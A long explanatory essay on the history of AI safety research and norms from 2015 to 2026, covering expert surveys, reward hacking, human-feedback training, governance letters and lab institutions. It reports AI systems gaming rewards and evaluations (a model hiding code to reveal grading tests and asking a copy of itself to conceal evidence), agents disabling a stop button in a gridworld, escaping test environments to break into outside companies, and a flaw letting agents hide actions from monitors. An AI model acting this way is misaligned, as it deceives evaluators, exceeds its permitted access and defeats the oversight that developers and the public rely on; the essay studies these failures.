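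| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported in MIT Technology Review that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline said that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about a threat. Russell was one of the 80 and had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him among the unconcerned. Bostrom would have fallen into the same group, because he too expected superintelligence later than many researchers did. Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

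Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, which did ask about harm. Among the most cited AI researchers who answered it, more than half gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The survey asked a better question, but its sample was weaker than Dafoe and Russell implied, since only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied. They were right about what Etzioni's poll measured, but it remains decent evidence for the narrower claim that few leading researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence within 25 years.

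Katja Grace and colleagues, including Dafoe, ran a much larger survey that same year. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Grace's team presented Russell's argument that a capable system with the wrong objective may do great harm, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Of those who answered, 11% said it was not a real problem, and another 19% thought it real but unimportant. The other 70% considered it at least moderately important, including 5% who placed it among the most important problems in the field.

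But the survey also asked how valuable it was to work on the problem then, compared with other problems in AI. About 63% said it was less valuable or much less valuable, and only about 8% said it was more valuable. This is probably the best evidence of what the field meant by "premature". Most researchers accepted that Russell had identified a problem and agreed with Ng that it could wait. At the same time, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted less. Such research includes work on the robustness of existing systems, so the two results are consistent.

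The forecasts of dates were much less stable. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, they gave the same chance within 122 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Rewording the question moved the average forecast by 77 years, so the researchers had no firm forecast for either side to cite.

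The views of the people who didn't reply are also unknown. Among respondents, 48% favoured giving safety research more priority, but the share of everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the non-respondents opposed it, to 89%, if they all supported it. Etzioni's poll has the same weakness, since the share of all Fellows who expected superintelligence eventually could be anywhere between 31% and 90%. Grace and colleagues compared people who replied with people who didn't, using public information such as citations and years of experience, and found little sign that these traits affected the forecasts. That is reassuring, but people who found the subject interesting may still have been more likely to answer.

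Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Replies | Share of those contacted | 50% chance that machines do every task better | Want more priority for safety research | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 48% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | about 2060 | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 70% | 5% |

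The forecast date for powerful AI hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in the seventh, after the public release of ChatGPT. The researchers of 2016 had also expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and it could do so several years sooner. On this evidence, researchers have tended to underestimate progress, at least in language. They came to think that powerful AI was nearer and that safety deserved more work, but their typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe didn't change.

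The 2023 survey repeated the question about Russell's argument, and 54% of respondents called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. Some of the increase may come from the wider sample, which covered six conferences and journals instead of two.

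## 2016 to 2019: safety restated as machine-learning problems

Ng had said that he didn't know how to work productively on the dangers of advanced AI. Sixteen months later, in June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which described five problems as "ready for experimentation today" and suggested experiments for each. One of the six, Paul Christiano, had support from his FLI grant, which included money from Musk.

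Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by a poorly designed system, whatever its level of ability. They expected accidents to matter more as systems learned by trial and error, worked in more complicated surroundings and acted without waiting for a person's approval. They deliberately avoided superintelligence, agreeing with critics such as the computer scientist Ernest Davis that arguments about extreme scenarios tend to be speculative and imprecise.

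### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. Suppose it knocks over a vase because the shortest path goes through it. This is a side effect, a harmful change to something the objective doesn't mention. As in Russell's argument about omitted variables, the vase counts for nothing in the reward, so saving a second justifies any amount of broken china. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office contains a great many breakable things. Weld and Etzioni's softbots had depended on people listing what to protect. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general, so that the robot maximises

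reward for the task − λ × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state),

where λ sets the price of change. The hard part is choosing the baseline. If it is the state of the office that morning, the robot will also try to undo changes that people make. If it is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, people can move things freely, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is holding a heavy box. Somebody also has to define distance. A spinning fan changes constantly under one description and not at all under another.

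Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for cleaning up can make messes to clean, like the textbook's vacuum cleaner. This usually happens because designers reward something easy to measure that normally goes along with what they want. A robot that uses more bleach may normally clean more, but one rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Amodei and colleagues proposed a second system that searches for situations the robot rates highly and a person would rate badly. They also suggested trip wires, which are loopholes that designers leave open on purpose and monitor so that they can stop a robot that uses one. They warned that a capable enough system might recognise a trip wire and do harm elsewhere.

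Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when its true objective takes too much effort to check often. For a robot that cleans an office, the true objective might be how satisfied the office manager would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask her about every object. Training takes thousands of attempts, too many for her to inspect, so designers use a quicker test such as how much dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by sweeping dirt under the rug. The proposed solution is to show the robot its score on the true objective for a small share of its attempts, perhaps 10%, and have it learn to predict that score for the rest.

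Safe exploration means learning without doing serious damage. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Many training methods explore by choosing some actions at random, regardless of danger. If 1% of a robot's actions are random and one random action in a thousand is disastrous, it will cause a disaster about once every 100,000 actions, and training can easily take a million actions. One approach is to allow free exploration only where the robot can recover from its worst possible action. If a drone is high above the ground, for example, someone has time to take over.

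Distribution shift affects the robot if it learns to clean on factory floors and then moves to an office, where it may use chemicals that are far too harsh or try to wash the office dog. Like Dietterich's insect classifier, it can be confident and wrong about things that were missing from its training. One approach is to estimate performance in the new setting by giving each training example x the weight

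p\*(x) / p₀(x),

where p\* is how common such examples are in use and p₀ is how common they were in training. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in clean recordings and 30% in noisy ones, and 90% of its training recordings are clean. Its average error is 7.5%. If only 10% of recordings in use are clean, the weights are 1/9 for clean and 9 for noisy recordings, and the estimated error rises to 27.5%. The estimate assumes that the right answer for any given recording hasn't changed, which nobody can check without new labelled data. It also fails completely if the training data contains no noisy recordings.

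The list is a good answer to Ng, because a graduate student could start work on any of its five problems immediately. It also partly answers Littman, who had complained that researchers on long-term risk couldn't tell whether they were making progress. But it doesn't show that results on these problems would apply to much more capable systems. Amodei and colleagues conceded that in the relatively simple systems of 2016 the problems might not occur, or designers might fix them without much harm.

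### The boat that circled for points

A good example of reward hacking appeared six months later, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a video game about racing boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for progressing around it. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its points, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets over and over, just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

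OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well its systems played racing games. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people, so the score was a faulty measure of capability as well as a faulty objective.

DeepMind (2020) later explained the circling as a mistake in reward shaping, the practice of giving a system some reward on the way to its goal so that it learns faster. There is a safe way to do this. Give every position s a number Φ(s), such as the share of the course completed, and pay the agent

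Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

for each move. The payments add up to zero over any path that returns to its starting point, so the agent gains nothing by circling. (The full version adjusts for how much the agent discounts future rewards.) The proof that such payments never change which behaviour is best comes from a 1999 paper by Daishi Harada, Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng. Ng had been doing productive work on this corner of the problem, with Russell, 16 years before he compared the whole subject to overpopulation on Mars.

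### Learning from human preferences

A joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind tried to do without a written reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the choices by giving every moment a reward. If the rewards in clip A add up to R_A and those in clip B to R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

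e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

For example, if the predicted rewards total 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the network predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If people choose B more than 27% of the time, training lowers A's total relative to B's. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise the predicted reward, and its behaviour provides new clips for people to compare.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
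|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Better than training on the true score in one game, worse in several |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | The robot lands upright and repeats the flip |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Works for much of the time |

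People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, which took between 30 minutes and five hours for the robotics tasks and the Atari games. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game would cost about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 in computing. The backflip is the most impressive result, because a good backflip is easy to recognise but very hard to define with a formula. The evidence is thin in places, because each result with human feedback comes from a single training run and the researchers themselves judged the backflips.

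The method also produced a new form of reward hacking. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up the same volley forever. The network had learned only part of what people wanted. The team concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

Christiano and colleagues described their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game in which a robot has to find out what a human wants. But their agent maximises the average prediction of several networks as if it were correct. It therefore lacks the uncertainty that mattered most for Russell's off switch and that would give it a reason to let people stop it.

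### Gridworlds with a hidden score

By late 2017 researchers had examples of these failures but no standard set of tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, introduced one. Each test is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In most tests the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The agent sees this reward but not a separate performance score, which reflects what the researchers actually want.

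In the test for side effects, a box blocks the direct path. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a later study that reuses the test, reports both the agent's reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wants. An agent that pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, earns a reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35. An agent that takes a slightly longer route and pushes the box aside gets 43 on both. Maximising the reward therefore raises it by 2 points but lowers the hidden score by 8.

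Another test puts Russell's coffee robot on a grid. The direct route takes 8 steps, but in half of all attempts a cell halfway along it stops the agent for the rest of the 100 steps. The agent earns 42 if it gets through and about −100 if it doesn't, an average of −29. It can also take a 12-step route over a button that disables the stopping mechanism and earn 38 every time, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button.

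Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each test. On four of the tests, both programs earned high rewards but low hidden scores. In one, they pushed the box to a spot from which they could not move it back. In another, they took a forbidden shortcut whenever their supervisor was absent. In a small copy of the boat race, they moved back and forth over one tile, and in a garden they put a bucket over their heads, which made all the tomatoes look watered. A2C also learned to press the button that kept it from being stopped, while Rainbow learned neither to avoid nor to seek being stopped, as theorists had predicted for its kind of algorithm.

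These results are less surprising than they sound because the programs never saw the hidden score. Leike and colleagues admitted that an agent has no obvious way to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious sprinkler. A toy test can confirm that an argument such as Russell's works in a case where every step is visible, and it lets researchers compare remedies with little effort. It can't show how often such failures happen in real products or how much harm they do. Passing is also weak evidence of safety because, as Leike and colleagues pointed out, tests can reveal problems but can't prove there are none.

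In the other four tests, the reward and the hidden score are the same, but something makes the reward hard to earn. Leike and colleagues called these robustness problems, a narrower use of the word than Dietterich's because it excludes mistaken goals. In one test, the edge of a lava lake moves by one cell after training. Both programs then scored terribly, averaging −72.5 and −78.5, and sometimes ran straight into the lava.

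An agent that learns to avoid the lava earns more reward, so ordinary work on capability should eventually solve that problem. People who expected reliability to come with capability were probably right about tests like this one. They were probably wrong about tests like the one with the bucket, because an agent that takes the bucket off its head earns less reward. Leike and colleagues concluded that mistaken rewards deserved a higher priority.

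### Was this just engineering?

Amodei and colleagues argued that bad rewards keep arising from the same few causes, such as goals that a system can only partly observe, so research on those causes might help more than fixing each case separately. They had anticipated a version of an objection that a sceptic could raise, that this work is ordinary engineering under a new name because competent designers already test their systems and correct bad rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem supports the case for research on causes, because it rules out a whole class of mistakes at once. The theorem is also ordinary machine-learning research, which suggests that the sceptic is right to call the work ordinary but wrong to conclude that it is unnecessary.

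A more serious criticism is that the five problems leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of them with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, the driver could have overridden the system at any time, but he had come to rely on it and did not react. Raji and Dobbe concluded that AI safety research neglected how companies build, test and supervise their systems.

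They are right about those crashes, because no improvement to a reward function would have made Uber's managers check on their operators. But good supervision isn't enough either. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that some methods of software safety engineering apply to AI, but argues that developers can't rely on them alone. For example, OpenAI's staff were watching the boat and noticed it circling, but they still needed a way to tell the agent what they meant by racing.

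### Preferences in language models

Christiano's method suited language models well because it is much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a formula for a good answer. In 2020 a group that again included Christiano and Amodei used human feedback to train models to summarise text, and OpenAI then used it to train models to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites both projects. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in this way, the method became a standard step in building chatbots. Safety research had become a way to make a better product, as Russell had hoped when he compared alignment to containment in fusion.

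*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) explains that a language model trained on human preferences can learn to exploit errors in the network that predicts those preferences. It then produces incoherent or unwanted text that the network rates highly, which is the same problem that arose in Pong. Newer methods that train on the comparisons directly, without a separate network, have shown similar behaviour.

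Çağatan and Zhao also mention sycophancy, the flattery Russell complained of in chatbots. OpenAI acknowledged it in one of its models in April 2025. Sycophancy may be harder to fix. Fresh comparisons help when the network's predictions of what people prefer are wrong, but if people do prefer answers that agree with them, the predictions are already correct and more comparisons will only reinforce the flattery.

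### Reward hacking in 2026

Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. This avoids errors in predicting people's preferences, but the tests, like other objectives, can leave out something that matters.

Çağatan and Zhao reran the gridworlds with language models, which received a text version of the grid and a list of moves but no statement of the goal. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, and continued even after its written reasoning described this behavior. A Chinese model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps.

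They then trained four smaller models on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both scores. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 points of reward in the boat race, but their hidden score was near zero. Completing laps would have given them a hidden score of about 50. Cheating did not earn more reward than racing properly, which had earned the Qwen3 model 24 points. The trained models had found the trick first and kept using it. In another test, prompts that encouraged a model to explore only delayed the same outcome. On the shifted lava, by contrast, training worked for models of every size, much as one would expect from Leike and colleagues' argument.

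These are still toy tests, and part of the gap comes from withholding the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Evidence from a leading system is therefore more informative. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The measure uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

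GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the task. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
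|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the estimates robust. It noted that the wording of its instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. Still, this is the same problem as in CoastRunners, on a much larger scale. Ten years after a faulty score made one agent look like a good racer in 2016, evaluators could not say within a factor of 20 how capable a leading model was, because it had not reliably done the tasks as they intended.

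METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.) But in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may just be better at avoiding detection. Amodei and colleagues had given the same warning about trip wires.

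## 2015 to 2026: how far research norms moved

By 2026 robustness and benefit had plenty of official support. Whether they had become first-class goals depends on whether one judges by signed statements, new institutes or changes in laboratories' work. Signing a statement requires almost no sacrifice, but founding an institute costs money, and a laboratory that changes its work can lose its lead over its rivals.

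### From more research to limits on development

In January 2017 FLI held what CSER (2017) described as a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The attendees debated a list of principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of attendees supported. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) begin by stating that the goal of research should be to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". That is nearly what Russell had asked for in 2014, and it goes further than the open letter.

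The later Asilomar principles are easier to accept. Under one, AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", which excuses developers when nobody knows how to verify a system's safety. Another advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because there is no consensus, a position both Russell and Brooks could have accepted. Under a third, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but no one is assigned to check that they do. Within days, Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow. They cover only explanations of harm and of judicial decisions, and he wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of advanced systems as well.

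Most of the later statements concerned limits on development.

| Date | Statement | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | FLI's open letter | More research on robust and beneficial AI | 11,251 |
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles | Beneficial AI as the goal of research | 5,720 |
| March 2023 | FLI's pause letter | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
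| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Global priority for reducing the risk | Over 350 at release |
| 2025 | FLI's statement on superintelligence | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 106,385 |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | US support for tools that could slow development | 1,224 |

Some later requests were weaker than earlier ones. No major laboratory paused in response to the March 2023 letter. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The 2026 letter also asks for much less than the 2025 statement, but its signatories work for the companies it would slow down.

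Anyone can sign the Future of Life Institute's letters, so the large totals don't show how many researchers signed. In an older breakdown, the institute counted 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among the first 3,542 signatories of the Asilomar principles, or about a third.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, all signed the 2015 letter. Hinton and Bengio later signed both the extinction statement and the call for a ban, and Bengio also signed the pause letter. LeCun signed none of the three. Hinton said in May 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Timing was also the point on which LeCun had always differed from Russell.

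Opinion also moved among people who had been calm in 2015. That January Horvitz had said he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of AI. But *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) listed catastrophic outcomes among ten priorities for the field, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". Peter Stone, one of the four co-authors, had chaired the 2016 Stanford panel that found no cause for concern about an imminent threat. The four gave no probabilities and may still have thought a catastrophe unlikely, but they wanted laws to keep powerful systems off the market if those systems fell short of standards of due diligence.

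### Why employees asked a government for help

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

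Zvi Mowshowitz listed the letter's best-known signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Three of them, Amodei, Olah and John Schulman, had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three other researchers. By 2026 Amodei ran Anthropic, Olah was a co-founder there, and Schulman was chief scientist of another company. Jan Leike, who led the gridworlds paper, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who had worked with Russell on the off-switch game and now led safety at Google DeepMind.

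Most of their colleagues did not sign. Mowshowitz quoted an early count that compared signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. By that count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with roughly 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, or 4% across the three.

The employee count includes sales and office staff, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. Still, about half of these signatures came from the company whose founders had worried about safety from the start, and we can't tell what the other 96% of the staff thought.

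Nate Soares of MIRI, who had signed the 2015 letter, thought the new one understated the danger. He said experts disagreed about whether AI had a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed in the same way about whether a bridge would collapse would close it. Mowshowitz replied that a stronger letter would have attracted fewer important signatures. He is probably right, since the same trade-off had produced the bland wording of the 2015 letter.

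The signatories wanted to involve a government mainly because competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to slow down or race, and numbers represent how much one of them values each result.

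| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, racing is worth one point more. Both therefore race and get 1, although they could have had 3 each. A penalty can change this. If inspectors catch a laboratory that races with probability q and fine it F, slowing down becomes the better choice when

q × F > 1.

With a fine of 4 points, inspectors need to catch racers more than a quarter of the time. If inspectors can't detect secret training at all, no fine is large enough to deter it. This explains why the letter asked for technical tools as well as rules.

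### Institutions with money but little power

The new institutions had more money than the 2015 grant programme, but few could make anyone do anything.

| Started | Institution or rule | Money | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI | $1 billion promised | From 2018, a charter that put safety ahead of winning a race |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | About $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy | Nothing of other laboratories; Russell and colleagues did research |
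| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | Contributions from Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft | Agreement to a list of principles |
| 2019 | GARD, a US military research programme | Public funds | Defences against adversarial examples |
| 2020 | NeurIPS impact statements | None | A statement in each paper about its possible effects on society |
| 2023 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a US National Science Foundation programme | $20 million | Research on systems with strong evidence of safety |
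| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million for the taskforce that preceded it | Tests of leading models, by agreement with developers |

OpenAI's charter contains the most demanding promise. If another project that cared about safety and shared OpenAI's values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and nobody outside can enforce the promise. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist signed a letter describing intense pressure on every company not to slow down unilaterally, which suggests he wouldn't rely on such promises either.

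Part of the difficulty was financial. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which was meant to free it from having to earn a return. It later said it had received about $135 million of the $1 billion donors had promised. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing, and from then on it had investors to consider as well as its charter.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had power over researchers because their careers depend on getting papers accepted. In 2020 it required authors to discuss the possible social consequences of their work, although theorists could state that the requirement did not apply to them. The following year the organisers made it part of a checklist. Authors had to think about harm at least briefly, but they didn't have to change their research.

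### What influential papers valued

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, provide the best evidence about practice in the first years of the shift. They studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They examined each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, covering more than 3,500 sentences, and noted every quality that its authors treated as desirable. They started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights, and added other values as they found them.

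| What the paper does | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Mentions a need of society | 32% |
| Explains at least partly how the work would meet that need | 15% |
| Mentions any possible harm | 2% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

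Such coding involves judgement, so pairs of annotators worked independently on 40 of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time, but two people would often agree by chance because most values are absent from most sentences. Birhane and colleagues therefore also calculated kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was a moderate 0.45 for the values in a paper but 0.79 for discussion of harm, so the finding that matters most here is among the more reliable.

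The high figure for performance includes some work on robustness, so it doesn't show that researchers ignored the subject. One sentence that Birhane and colleagues print as an example of performance describes a training method that achieves "high robust accuracy". Robustness had entered influential papers as another score to improve, much as it had in the contests over altered pictures. The same papers treated performance as an average that gives every prediction equal weight, so rare failures still had little effect on the score. The goal of making AI beneficial made far less progress, and a paper could become one of the most cited of its year without saying whom it would help or hurt.

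The study sampled highly cited papers, which show what the field rewards but may not be typical of it. The sample ends in 2019, before the NeurIPS rule and ChatGPT. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to abstracts from other parts of computer science. But abstracts have little room to discuss harm, and when Birhane and colleagues tried automatic methods, the results favoured values that are easy to recognise.

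The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, a small share for a first-class goal. That figure understates the attention safety gets, since a paper that presents a new classifier and tests it on altered pictures may not count as a safety paper.

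Researchers' stated goals have changed more than their publications. In March 2025, AAAI released a report by a panel on the future of AI research, led by AAAI president Francesca Rossi. It included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of those surveyed, 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such a system, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

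The change of goal that Russell proposed had therefore become a respectable majority opinion, at least among those who chose to reply. FLI's request for a ban later that year went well beyond it. The survey question was also easy to agree with, because researchers could say that risk matters without having to give anything up.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to raise their score. Axios reported that they had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI's own researchers had been writing about this kind of reward hacking since the boat race ten years earlier, but the company hadn't protected itself against it everywhere. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, that its monitoring had not covered every training run and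 every use of a model with tools. The norm failed here because people knew about the danger but had not made anyone responsible for watching every case.

As part of the repair, OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

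OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every step of its output, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious kind of alert, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Wiener's warning about speed still applies, since fast software can do a lot in an hour. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of what it monitors. At that rate, the $11 million spent on FLI's 2015 programme would pay for monitoring only $55 million worth of computing.

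### Astra and the second pause

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model is better evidence that a norm influenced the company's decisions. Since 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, has required the company to reduce the risks of any "Critical"-level model while it is still in development, even if nobody plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as the policy required.

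According to OpenAI, Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the company was applying a rule it had written in advance to a model that had not yet hurt anyone. The example would be stronger if someone outside OpenAI had applied the rule. OpenAI set the threshold and ran the tests, and its leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework. OpenAI also made the decision 17 days after disclosing the attack, when carrying on as usual would have been hard to defend.

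The stricter controls did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI restarted on 1 October, after setting teams of agents to break out of the new environment and fixing the flaws they found. Meanwhile, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

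At the end of September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributed the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. A company with no such norm might have overruled them, but one that cared only about profit might also have shelved the release, because it would not want to sell customers a model that acts without permission. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Unauthorised access to computers is a crime in most countries, and further incidents could have led to lawsuits as well as lost business.

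The other companies' records are mixed. According to KTVU, Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had searched 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had broken into three organisations. An average score over those runs would have hidden these failures. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had carried out three break-ins in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

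### Who gets to look inside?

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written a 2025 paper that urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable because it partly shows how AI agents reach their decisions. OpenAI's researchers later used such reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carried The Wall Street Journal's account, the company suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. They denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

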